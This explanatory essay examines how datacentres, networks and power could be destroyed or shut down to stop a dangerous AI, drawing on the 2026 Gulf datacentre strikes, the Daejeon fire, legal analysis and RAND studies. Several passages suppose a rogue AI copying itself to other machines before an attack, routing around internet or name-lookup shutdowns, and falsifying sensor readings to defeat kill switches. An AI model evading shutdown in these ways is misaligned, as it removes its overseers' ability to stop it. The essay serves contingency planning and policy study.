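If the people who run a datacentre refuse to turn it off, an armed opponent can still destroy the building. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike damaged a third in Bahrain. These datacentres provided general cloud computing, and Iran wasn't trying to stop a dangerous AI. The strikes are still useful evidence, because a strike does much the same damage whatever the computers are running.

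### The strikes on Amazon's datacentres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring countries. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, dates the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE to 1 March and the one in Bahrain to soon afterwards. Lawfare gives the date as 2 March. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, at first said only that "objects" had hit its buildings. According to The Stack, it confirmed that they were drones nearly 36 hours after first reporting a disruption.

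Accounts of the Bahrain strike differ. AWS said a drone struck close to its building, while RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites a claim by Iran's Fars News Agency that the attack was deliberate. Klonowska and Schmitt think the drone may have narrowly missed the datacentre, or that Iran may have been aiming at something else.

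The strikes damaged the buildings, interrupted their power and started fires. The water used to fight the fires damaged more equipment. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that firefighters shut off both the mains power and the generators while they worked. This also stopped equipment that had survived the blast.

AWS groups its datacentres into regions, each with several *availability zones*, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, customers who have spread their work across the region can continue in the others. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and caused a long power outage in one zone in Bahrain. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones at once defeated the standard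 recovery plans, which rely on neighbouring zones to back each other up.

About 60 AWS services failed or ran poorly. According to the digital-rights organisation SMEX, the businesses affected included the taxi and delivery company Careem and two payment companies, Alaan and Hubpay. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and online platform also went down, which the bank blamed on a regional IT disruption without naming AWS.

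404 Media reported that AWS told customers to restore their work from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". Only customers who had already made such backups could do this, because AWS leaves that to them. Others could copy whatever data they could still reach. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026) reports that most customers of the worst-hit UAE zone resumed operations elsewhere by one of these methods.

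The datacentres have taken much longer to recover than their customers. On 30 April, AWS expected repairs in the UAE to take several months, and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Work was continuing on the other two UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). AWS has given no date for full recovery in either country and doesn't plan another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

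### Iran's reasons and the later strikes

Iranian media said the first strikes were meant "to identify the role" of the datacentres in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. Klonowska and Schmitt find it unclear how bombing a building could identify what it was for. The Intercept (2026) instead reports that Iran wanted to highlight that role, which would be a more plausible motive.

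The US military uses AWS, and Kahn reports that this includes running Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work. Nobody outside the governments and companies involved seems to know whether any of that work took place at the damaged sites. It is also unknown whether the strikes interrupted any military computing. Iran could see that it had damaged the buildings, but it may not have known what computing, if any, it had stopped.

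The table lists the attacks that followed the first Gulf strikes. The only source for some of them is the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) also reports that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two datacentres in Tehran on 5 March.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Tehran | US and Israeli forces bombed at least two datacentres | Reports; the extent of the damage is unclear |
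| 23 March | Bahrain | Drone activity disrupted AWS again | AWS confirmed the disruption |
| 1 April | Bahrain | An attack caused a fire at a company's site | The government confirmed the fire; a newspaper's source identified AWS |
| By 2 April | Dubai | The IRGC said it had struck an Oracle datacentre | IRGC claim, which a later trade report accepted |
| July | Bahrain | The IRGC said it had destroyed AWS's central infrastructure | IRGC claim, without confirmation from AWS |

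The entry for 23 March comes from The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (2026) describes the fire on 1 April, on which Amazon did not comment. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) and W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) report the two IRGC claims, and Capacity reports the Oracle strike as fact.

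Iran's stated reasons for the strikes changed. In April the IRGC said its strikes were a response to the killing of Iranians. In July it cited an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction. At the end of March it had named 18 companies as potential targets. Simanjuntak describes all 18 as American, but EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) says the list included G42, an AI company from the UAE.

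The attacks in Bahrain suggest that one strike may not be enough to close a group of datacentres. The region kept partly working after the first strike, and went completely offline only when a second zone failed in April. An attacker who wanted to stop a well-backed-up service might therefore have to hit several buildings and then prevent repairs, and even that would affect only one region. Moffet and Travers count more than 900 AWS datacentres, so the three damaged in the first strikes were about 0.3 per cent of the total.

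The strikes have also not ended AI investment in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM reports that work has generally continued on more than $100 billion worth of projects, though insurance costs have risen sharply and the UAE is considering splitting its largest planned AI campus across several sites.

### The fire in Daejeon

A datacentre can suffer similar damage without a war. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the South Korean government's datacentre in Daejeon while workers were moving the batteries without having properly disconnected the power. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that a state audit found the work had passed through a chain of subcontractors to two unlicensed firms. The datacentre's staff had asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment, for fear of damaging it.

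The fire destroyed 96 government systems and interrupted several hundred more. The government first counted 647 affected services, but Segye Ilbo's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구* gives the final number as 709. Engineers could restart many of them quickly because the fire had damaged the lower floors less. After four days they had restored 91 services, including the main government website, according to Sakshi Post's *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea*.

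The destroyed systems took longer because the government had to set them up again at another datacentre, in Daegu. Officials first expected a full recovery to take two weeks, then at least four, but it took 95 days. The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), nearly six times the datacentre's own estimate.

All the services came back, but some data was lost. Tom's Hardware reports that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups. The exception was G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working documents. The government lost all 858 terabytes stored on it. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that the loss affected about 191,000 people in 74 agencies.

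Reports differ on why G-Drive had no usable backup. The Asia Business Daily says G-Drive's size and slow storage made an external backup impossible. ZDNet Korea's *3000억 DR 시장 열린다* (2026) says the servers and backup equipment were in the same space, and that copying to a remote site had not worked properly. A backup in the same space protects against a broken drive, but a fire can destroy both copies.

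The Gulf strikes and the Daejeon fire had very different causes, but in both cases the location of the copies decided what survived.

| Site | Data with a copy elsewhere | Data with no copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bahrain | Customers restored it in other regions | Lost, even though the region had several zones |
| AWS, worst-hit UAE zone | Customers restored it in other zones or regions | Lost |
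| Daejeon | The government rebuilt the systems | Lost, including 858 terabytes on G-Drive |

Bahrain shows that "elsewhere" may have to be quite far away. Separate buildings are enough to protect against an ordinary fire, but an enemy can attack several buildings in the same country.

An AI developer could back up its weights much more easily than the Korean government could have backed up G-Drive. At 10 gigabits per second, copying G-Drive's 858 terabytes would take almost eight days, while copying the 1.05-terabyte version of Mistral Large 4 would take 14 minutes. A checkpoint for resuming training is larger because it also holds information about the progress of the run, but even one ten times the size of the weights would take less than two and a half hours. A serious developer is therefore likely to have a copy in another building, and probably in another city.

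A developer worried about theft is less likely to keep off-site copies of a model's weights, since each copy gives thieves another target. A very secretive project might therefore keep its weights in one place. A strike there could destroy the model, though the attacker would struggle to know in advance that no other copies existed.

### What a strike removes

A successful strike destroys some or all of a datacentre's chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. It doesn't affect weights stored elsewhere, and the engineers who survive still know how to build the system.

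How long the damage lasts depends on what the owner has to replace, and on how many other customers want the same equipment.

| What has to be replaced or restored | Time |
|---|---|
| AWS's damaged Gulf sites | No full recovery after more than seven months |
| The Daejeon government systems | 95 days |
| A large power transformer | About 128 weeks on average in 2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie |
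| A new site with 100,000 AI chips | 122 days, according to xAI, in an existing building |
| Weights with an off-site copy | Minutes or hours, once suitable chips are available |

These times are not directly comparable. xAI took 122 days in 2024 with chips it had already arranged to buy, in a country at peace. A developer rebuilding after an attack might have to wait for chips that manufacturers had promised to others, though a determined government could take chips from less important users. The transformer figure is an average for new orders, and an owner with a spare transformer or its own generators might not have to wait.

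War slows replacement in other ways. EnterpriseAM reports that some datacentre construction in the Gulf has been delayed by supply problems, caused partly by the number of companies building at once and partly by the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. AWS also has little reason to install expensive equipment in a building that Iran might hit again.

A developer that can move its work to another site doesn't have to wait for the original building to be rebuilt. Suppose a strike destroys a training site halfway through a 90-day run, and the developer has been sending a checkpoint off-site once a day. On average, the developer loses half a day of computation. If moving to another site takes a week, the delay depends mainly on how many chips are available there. The table assumes that training speed is proportional to the number of chips.

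| What the developer does | Delay to the finished model |
|---|---|
| Moves to a site with equally many chips | About 8 days |
| Moves to a site with half as many | About 53 days |
| Moves to a site with a tenth as many | About 417 days |
| Waits eight months for a replacement | About 8 months |

With half the chips, for example, the remaining 45.5 days of work take 91 days, about 46 days longer than planned, plus a week for the move. A developer whose only other site had a tenth of the chips would do better to wait for the replacement. Destroying one building could therefore delay a small project by most of a year, but it could delay a company with several large datacentres by only a week. The company would also have to interrupt its existing work at the other site.

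If the AI system had already been trained, bombing a datacentre would only reduce the number of copies the developer could run. Bombing is therefore a much better way to delay a new system than to remove an existing one.

Bombing a datacentre is an especially poor choice for a company trying to stop its own AI, because its staff could disconnect the machines without destroying the logs or endangering anyone nearby. A strike might be faster if an armed group had seized the site or a foreign government refused to act, but in those cases people, rather than the AI, would be preventing the shutdown.

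If a model had spread beyond its owner's machines, destroying datacentres would be slower than disconnecting them in any country whose authorities cooperated, and it would miss any undiscovered copies. AWS's customers moved their work because the company told them to, but a rogue AI that expected an attack might move beforehand to any other machines it could access.

### Attacks and threats by activists

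Activists and extremists have much weaker weapons than Iran. Their best-known actions against AI companies in 2025 and 2026 targeted offices and people, and did not interrupt any model's operation. The group that claimed responsibility for the January blackout in Berlin mentioned AI's energy use, but it attacked the electricity supply.

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. No attack followed. Stop AI said it had already expelled the man for assaulting another member and had warned the police that he might be dangerous to AI developers. It also repeated its commitment to non-violence.

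In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a suspect soon afterwards at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, condemned the attack.

Many people who consider advanced AI extremely dangerous oppose attacks on datacentres by individuals, including some who would accept military force by governments. Yudkowsky, for instance, has argued that states should be willing to bomb a datacentre that violates an international agreement, but he opposes individual violence. His position is consistent because an agreement could in principle bind every developer, while an individual attacker can reach only one building at a time.

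There is also a strong practical case against sabotage by activists. If a fire destroyed one company's datacentre, the company would probably still have its model weights, and its competitors would have lost nothing. The attack could kill staff or firefighters. It would also give companies a reason to keep their sites secret and governments a reason to treat peaceful critics as a security threat, which would make any negotiated halt harder.

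### When a datacentre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects, which include most datacentres. An attacker may strike an object only if it is a *military objective*. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. These rules bind Iran, Israel and the United States as customary law, although none has joined the 1977 treaty that sets them out.

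For datacentres, the important questions are usually how an armed force uses the building now and how it intends to use it. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, a datacentre that processes military intelligence or runs military AI clearly makes an effective contribution to military action. A contract between the datacentre's owner and an army does not establish this, because the work may be done elsewhere. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must presume the building is civilian.

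Experts disagree about how these rules apply to the Gulf strikes. Moffet and Travers, international humanitarian law researchers at Queen's University Belfast, say the Iranian attacks were probably war crimes. They find no public evidence that any military was using the buildings or was going to. Vincent Boulanin, a military technology researcher, told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful.

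Klonowska and Schmitt agree that the strikes were unlawful if the datacentres had no military use, but think there is too little public information for a definite verdict. They doubt that the US military kept its most sensitive data there, because its rules generally require contractors to store data in the United States. Running AI close to the fighting would be a more plausible use, since it reduces delays in sending data. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) finds a serious argument that a datacentre supporting military operations can be a lawful target, but no public proof that these datacentres were supporting them.

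Part of this disagreement is only about how much to conclude from missing evidence. Iran may have had intelligence that it didn't publish, and a court would have to consider what its commanders knew when they ordered the attack. The reason Iranian media gave doesn't help Iran's case because, as Klonowska and Schmitt point out, an attacker must establish that a building is a military objective before striking it, and can't bomb it to find out.

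A deeper legal disagreement concerns *dual-use* datacentres, which serve both military and civilian customers. On the dominant view, enough military use turns the whole building into a military objective. An attack must still be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and civilian property must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree on whether that harm includes damage to the civilian part of the building.

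Suppose a datacentre has 1,000 servers, of which an army uses 50. The United States and Israel hold that the building is a single military objective, so the attacker doesn't have to count the loss of the other 950 as civilian damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count their loss, if it can identify them as civilian, and must take feasible steps to spare them. Under both views, the attacker must consider harm to people inside the building and damage to neighbouring buildings.

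Moffet and Travers doubt that any bombing could comply. A bomb can't hit only particular servers unless they are in a separate area, and one customer's data may be spread among many machines. They argue that bombing a mostly civilian datacentre may therefore be indiscriminate even if an army is using part of it. SMEX goes further, arguing that datacentres should not be lawful targets at all, though it also wants operators to separate military from civilian work so that their datacentres don't become lawful targets.

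The attacker must also consider foreseeable indirect harm, such as patients dying because a strike disabled a hospital's records. Inconvenience, such as being unable to order food, doesn't count. Lawyers have not settled whether to count more serious losses that cause no physical injury, such as the failure of a payment system. Attackers may struggle to predict these effects because datacentres don't usually disclose which services they host. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even cloud providers may not know.

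Backups also affect whether an attack on a datacentre is lawful. Klonowska and Schmitt say that striking one of several datacentres that hold the same military data may bring only a minimal advantage, because the enemy can recover the data from the others. Similarly, if copies of a model's weights exist elsewhere, destroying one copy brings little military advantage to weigh against the harm to civilians. The legal case for an attack would be stronger if it were meant to deprive the enemy of scarce chips that it was using for military operations.

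Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer and visiting professor at Harvard, told The Intercept that a datacentre could become a legal target if it is currently training a language model that an army uses in its operations, but that having trained the model in the past is not enough. This limit roughly matches what an attack could achieve, since bombing the datacentre where a finished model was trained doesn't take the model away from the army.

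Datacentre workers are generally civilians, whom the law protects from direct attack. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that they may lose this protection if they directly participate in hostilities. Ordinary maintenance for a company with some military customers would be a weak basis for claiming that they had done so. A state that wanted to remove a project's expertise as well as its hardware would therefore usually have no lawful way to do it by force.

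Under these rules, an AI system is not a military objective merely because it might escape control. The rules apply only during an armed conflict and do not govern whether a state may start one. In peacetime, a government that wanted to bomb another country's AI datacentre would need the Security Council's authorisation or a claim of self-defence to justify using force under the United Nations Charter. Self-defence would be hard to argue if the AI had not yet attacked anyone and the other government denied that it was dangerous.

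## Shutting down the internet or using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse

An air strike can destroy a datacentre if the attacker knows where it is, but a rogue AI that had spread around the world might be running in thousands of places, most of them unknown. Besides hunter/killer AI and digital vermin, Vermeer's RAND paper of November 2025 considers two methods that the United States might use on its own against such an AI: shutting down the global internet, and exploding nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics. He leaves out air strikes and microwave weapons because he thinks they would be difficult to use on a global scale.

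Vermeer deals only with an extreme emergency. The AI in his scenario has spread worldwide or is about to, and officials have established that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. The AI is built into important physical and digital systems and can keep itself running without human maintenance. Today's models don't fit this description.

### Shutting down the internet

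The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop copies of an AI from spreading to new machines and coordinating with each other. It wouldn't switch off any of the copies. A government could try to shut down the internet by disrupting routing or name lookup, or by cutting physical links.

Routing directs data between the separate networks that make up the internet (about 200,000, by Vermeer's count). Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If the announcements stop, the network becomes unreachable even though its cables and computers still work. A routing error caused a large Facebook outage in 2021, according to the Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI*.

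To cause a global outage this way, the United States would need to simultaneously control nearly all the large backbone companies that connect other networks. Most of them are probably based abroad. Vermeer also expects monitoring systems to detect such a large disturbance and perhaps start reversing it automatically. Even a successful shutdown wouldn't contain an AI that could set up its own routes through smaller and private networks, which he thinks a highly capable AI might be able to do.

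A government has much more control over the internet in its own country. In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect, and most did so within hours. Vermeer thinks the United States might be able to isolate its internet from the rest of the world through its own backbone companies. This could protect a country that the AI hadn't reached, but it wouldn't remove copies that were already inside.

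Name lookup converts a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. The system depends on 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run and duplicate at nearly 2,000 places around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the other three in allied countries, so Vermeer thinks name lookup might be easier to shut down than routing. Lookups would not all fail immediately, because many other servers keep copies of the information, but he expects most to fail after about a day.

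This method depends on the AI needing names to find other machines. People use names because numerical addresses are hard to remember, but a program can store the numbers. An AI that had stored them could keep communicating while the people fighting it lost access to their email and websites. Of the three methods, this one seems the most likely to hurt the defenders more than the AI.

Physical disconnection would be harder for a program to get around. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,500 exchange points, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 submarine cables. Disconnecting the exchange points alone would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government. Traffic could still travel by satellite, over links within countries and through the private networks of large technology companies. Vermeer considers complete physical disconnection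 impossible to achieve quickly enough to be useful.

Gruetzemacher points out that even a partial shutdown could disrupt an AI, though he expects that copies would probably continue to spread. If the fastest connection an AI could find between two continents fell from 10 gigabits to 10 megabits per second, copying the 1.05-terabyte version of Mistral Large 4 would take nearly ten days instead of 14 minutes. But sending a page of written instructions would still take less than a hundredth of a second. Slow connections would therefore hinder new copies from reaching another continent much more than they would hinder existing copies from working together.

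Shutting down the internet would start harming people immediately. Vermeer says that industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military operations now depend on it. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for several days could severely disrupt the supply chains that move food and medicine. All copies of the AI would still exist, and people would have to organise the search for them without the internet.

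### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse* (HEMP) is a burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. It produces sudden high voltages in wires and cables, which can interrupt or destroy electronic equipment. Unlike an internet shutdown, it might therefore stop copies of an AI from running.

The United States saw some of these effects in 1962, when it exploded a hydrogen bomb high above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. According to *How to kill a rogue AI*, the pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii. Electronics have changed so much since then that the test is a poor guide to how a pulse would affect a modern datacentre.

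Vermeer concentrates on the first and fastest part of the pulse, which is the most dangerous to electronics. It can peak at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to produce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire. That could permanently damage small components. Equipment attached to long cables is more vulnerable because longer wires pick up more energy.

A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, so the same short wire inside would receive about 50 volts. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a significant amount. Many devices contain parts that protect them from static electricity, and these parts may also help against a pulse. The damage depends on so many details that Vermeer sees no practical way to predict it without setting off a real pulse. He thinks large computing facilities, the most obvious targets, may be especially well shielded.

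A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives less than half the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres receive more than three-quarters of it. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, about 15 million square kilometres, at that strength would therefore take about 150 explosions. Vermeer offers this as an extreme illustration. He estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100.

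The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the atmosphere and weakens the next. Nobody knows how long the gaps would have to be. They might give other governments, and an AI that survived the first explosions, time to prepare for the rest.

Covering a tenth of the land would be enough only if that tenth contained the hardware running the AI. To choose the right areas, officials would need to know roughly where that hardware was, and if they knew that, they could often use a less destructive method. Vermeer similarly prefers cutting the power to a group of datacentres or a region when officials can identify specific targets.

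A pulse might work better against power grids than against computers. Its slower, longer-lasting part can drive damaging currents through long transmission lines. But datacentres with their own generators would again keep power longer than most homes. Replacing damaged transformers could take years, and because of this damage, Vermeer thinks a pulse would make sense only against an existential threat.

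Even then, it would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI with shielded robots or backups of itself might recover faster than a country that had knocked out its own electricity, computers and communications, which it would need to keep fighting.

Other countries might also respond with nuclear weapons. Their governments would see American warheads approaching and then lose much of their own infrastructure, which would look like a first strike. Vermeer thinks even partner countries might retaliate unless the United States had convinced them of its intentions beforehand. He concludes that HEMP may not be viable, since it would require a pulse that works, enough available weapons, more harm to the AI than to people, and no retaliation.

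### Matching the response to the danger

Less destructive measures should normally come first. Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes by how much critical infrastructure they disrupt. He also distinguishes *adversarial* incidents, in which an AI deliberately works against human control, from *accidental* ones, in which people lose control because systems interact too quickly or because society has become too dependent on them.

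| Class | What the response disrupts | Measures against an adversarial AI | Measures in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one datacentre | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system | Automatic kill switches and mandatory human approval |
| 1 | Networks, groups of datacentres or robots | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and division of national networks |
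| 2 | Power, production and other essential infrastructure | Shutdown despite catastrophic harm to the public | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Partial internet shutdowns belong in Class 1. Gruetzemacher mentions a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) as a possible way to create Class 2 conditions. He would reserve Class 2 measures for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future. These measures could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

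The step from Class 0 to Class 1 may be abrupt. Gruetzemacher thinks that if shutting down one datacentre isn't enough, the AI has probably spread widely, so shutting down two or three is unlikely to be enough either. Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. They might fail against a capable AI that had moved to consumer devices.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit breakers*, automatic safeguards that engineers prepare in advance. US stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors shut down when measurements leave the safe range. For AI, circuit breakers would separate systems that are driving each other out of control.

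An adversarial AI would adapt to people's actions, so isolating it from other systems might not be enough. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends deliberate escalation, in which higher levels of government authorise increasingly severe measures. Each measure stays in force until investigators verify that the threat is gone. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where the steps also serve as signals to the enemy. Against an AI, they mainly keep the response proportionate and ensure that someone with enough authority approves it.

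He wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems if the breakers themselves fail or someone tampers with them. This is sensible for a link between two AI services, but cutting off a hospital's electricity this way could be deadly. Partly for this reason, Class 2 measures should rarely be automatic. A faulty sensor would cost investors some money if it halted trading, but it could kill people if it shut down a national grid.

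Gruetzemacher allows an exception when an AI might leave people unable to carry out a shutdown. An automatic Class 2 response with an extremely high threshold might then be useful. But officials probably couldn't verify such a threat quickly, and an AI able to disable the government might also be able to falsify the sensor readings. It is hard to see how a trigger could be reliable enough to justify this exception.

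Both approaches also require responders to know what kind of incident they are facing. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and acknowledges that it doesn't explain how to tell an accident from an attack, which might be the first thing officials need to know in an emergency.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise gives some idea of how officials might handle this uncertainty. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the others were analysts.

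In the first half, participants learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack without human control. The agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories.

Participants wanted very different responses depending on who they thought was responsible:

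- If it was China, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move quickly to deter or prevent Chinese action around Taiwan.
- If it was terrorists, the United States should build an international coalition, preferably including China.
- If it was a rogue AI, the United States should work with China immediately to lock down networks.

The United States couldn't realistically prepare to fight China while asking it to help shut down networks. Participants therefore wanted better ways to identify an attacker quickly. The Hugging Face incident supports their concern, since OpenAI needed a week to trace that attack to its own agents. A government might have less information than OpenAI had and might face an attacker who is trying to mislead it.

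Participants also looked for measures worth taking regardless of who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating datacentres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials could take most of these steps without accusing anyone.

Once they knew the attacker was an AI, participants in all four runs wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected datacentre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They thought the government had little ability to shut down robots and other computer-controlled equipment. Private companies own much of this equipment, and some of it comes from abroad. Some participants wanted manufacturers to build in physical switches that would work even if an attacker controlled the software.

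Participants in two runs discussed what the public should do but didn't reach agreement. Some thought civilians might have to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that people might destroy equipment the country needed to recover and make the crisis worse.

The exercise is weak evidence about how a real crisis would unfold. Smith and colleagues wrote a loss of control into the scenario, and in the second half they told participants who the attacker was. In reality, officials might have to choose between cooperating with China and confronting it while experts still disagreed about who the attacker was. The exercise is more useful for showing what experienced people would want to know. Participants also said they didn't know how much harm their emergency measures would do to society, which makes it difficult to decide whether to use them.

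### How likely the threat must be

A simple calculation shows how such a decision depends on its costs and chances. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *q* the probability that a drastic measure will stop it if it is, *L* the harm that success would avert and *C* the harm the measure itself would do. On average, the measure does more good than harm if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*q* × *L*).

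Suppose, with invented numbers, that shutting down much of the internet would do 100 units of harm and that success would avert 10,000. If the shutdown has a 20 per cent chance of working, it is worth doing when the threat is more than 5 per cent likely to be real. If it has a 2 per cent chance, the threat must be more than 50 per cent likely. If it has less than a 1 per cent chance, it isn't worth doing even when the threat is certainly real.

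A nuclear pulse might also provoke a war. If there is a 10 per cent chance of retaliation that would do 10,000 units of harm, the expected harm rises by 1,000 units.

| Harm from acting | Chance of success | How likely the threat must be |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | More than 5% |
| 100 | 0.02 | More than 50% |
| 50 | 0.2 | More than 2.5% |
| 1,100, including the risk of retaliation | 0.2 | More than 55% |
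| 1,100, including the risk of retaliation | 0.02 | Never worth acting |

These thresholds come from comparing action with doing nothing, but officials usually have other options. Suppose they could choose either the drastic shutdown or isolating a few datacentres, which would cost 5 and have a 0.15 chance of success. The shutdown would cost 95 more and add only 0.05 to the chance of success, so it would be the better choice only if the threat was more than 19 per cent likely to be real. If that likelihood was between about 0.3 per cent and 19 per cent, isolating the datacentres would be better.

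They might also be able to wait for better evidence. Suppose they could find out for certain within a day whether the threat was real, but the shutdown's chance of success, now 20 per cent, would fall in the meantime. If they think the threat is 30 per cent likely, they should wait only if that chance will still be at least about 18 per cent. If they think the threat is 6 per cent likely, they should wait even if the chance of success will fall to 5 per cent. Waiting is therefore a good response to a weak alarm but may be a serious mistake after a strong one.

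Gruetzemacher proposes a simpler rule: officials should use a class of measures when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage those measures would do. Under this rule, a shutdown that does 100 units of damage would be justified against a threat of about 100 units. That is correct only if the threat is certain and the shutdown is sure to work. If the shutdown had a 0.2 chance of working, even a certain threat would have to exceed 500 units to justify it. His threshold should therefore be a minimum.

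At the 5 per cent threshold, 19 out of 20 shutdowns would be false alarms. They would still be worthwhile on average, but a government that had shut down the internet several times for nothing might not get the public's cooperation again. If the possible harm is human extinction, almost any probability seems high enough, so someone could use this calculation to justify nearly anything. Estimates of *p* and *q* in such a crisis would be little better than guesses, so the formula is more useful for seeing which uncertainties affect the decision than for making it.

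Preparation also helps, because halving the harm from a shutdown halves the probability required to justify one, as in the third row of the table. Gruetzemacher recommends reducing the harm by making supplies of food, medicine and electricity more resilient. Leaders would then be more willing to authorise a shutdown. He adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI from trying to take control. This is speculative, since it requires an AI that plans far enough ahead to be deterred but doesn't think it can avoid the shutdown. Resilience would be valuable anyway, because storms and human attackers also cut off power and networks.

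### The case for planning

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide. Vermeer therefore argues that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis, because acting alone at the last minute would be risky and probably ineffective. They should also make every effort to prevent such a crisis, since they may have no way to end one.

The first conclusion applies to the methods he studied, which had to be fast, global and available to one country. These requirements exclude many of the more promising responses. If governments had agreed in advance what to do, each could shut down the networks and datacentres in its own territory, doing less damage than a single global measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that spreading an AI across many machines doesn't necessarily make it uncontrollable. Isolation between systems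 and coordinated shutdown procedures can preserve control if planners consider everything that could continue after they switch off one part.

At present such coordination would be mostly voluntary. Perez finds no legal instrument that obliges the companies sharing an AI deployment to cooperate. The campaign against the Conficker worm also relied on volunteers, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". This lack of authority was tolerable against a dormant worm, but a rogue AI could keep running on the infrastructure of a single large provider that refused to disconnect.

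Some preparations take years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up", in which world leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. They would deal with the emergency first, then monitor computing power worldwide. But they could do this only if engineers had already developed the necessary technology and governments knew where the chips were.

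One such technology is an AI chip that runs only with valid authorisation, which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024, according to Axios. If it worked, officials could stop the chips an AI was using by withdrawing authorisation, without cutting off electricity or the internet. Versions of the technology exist, but it would have to withstand determined attempts to bypass it, and countries would have to ensure that all the most advanced chips included it. Chips already in use without it would be unaffected.

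Planning can be worthwhile even if the emergency is unlikely. In the invented example, suppose the chance of a real emergency is 1 per cent and a plan would raise the chance of success from 2 to 20 per cent. The plan would avert 18 units of harm on average, nearly a fifth of the harm from one shutdown. Vermeer considers an extinction-level catastrophe improbable. He told Vox that less extreme losses of control are likely enough to prepare for, but said of a malevolent AI spread across the world, "We have only bad options left to us."

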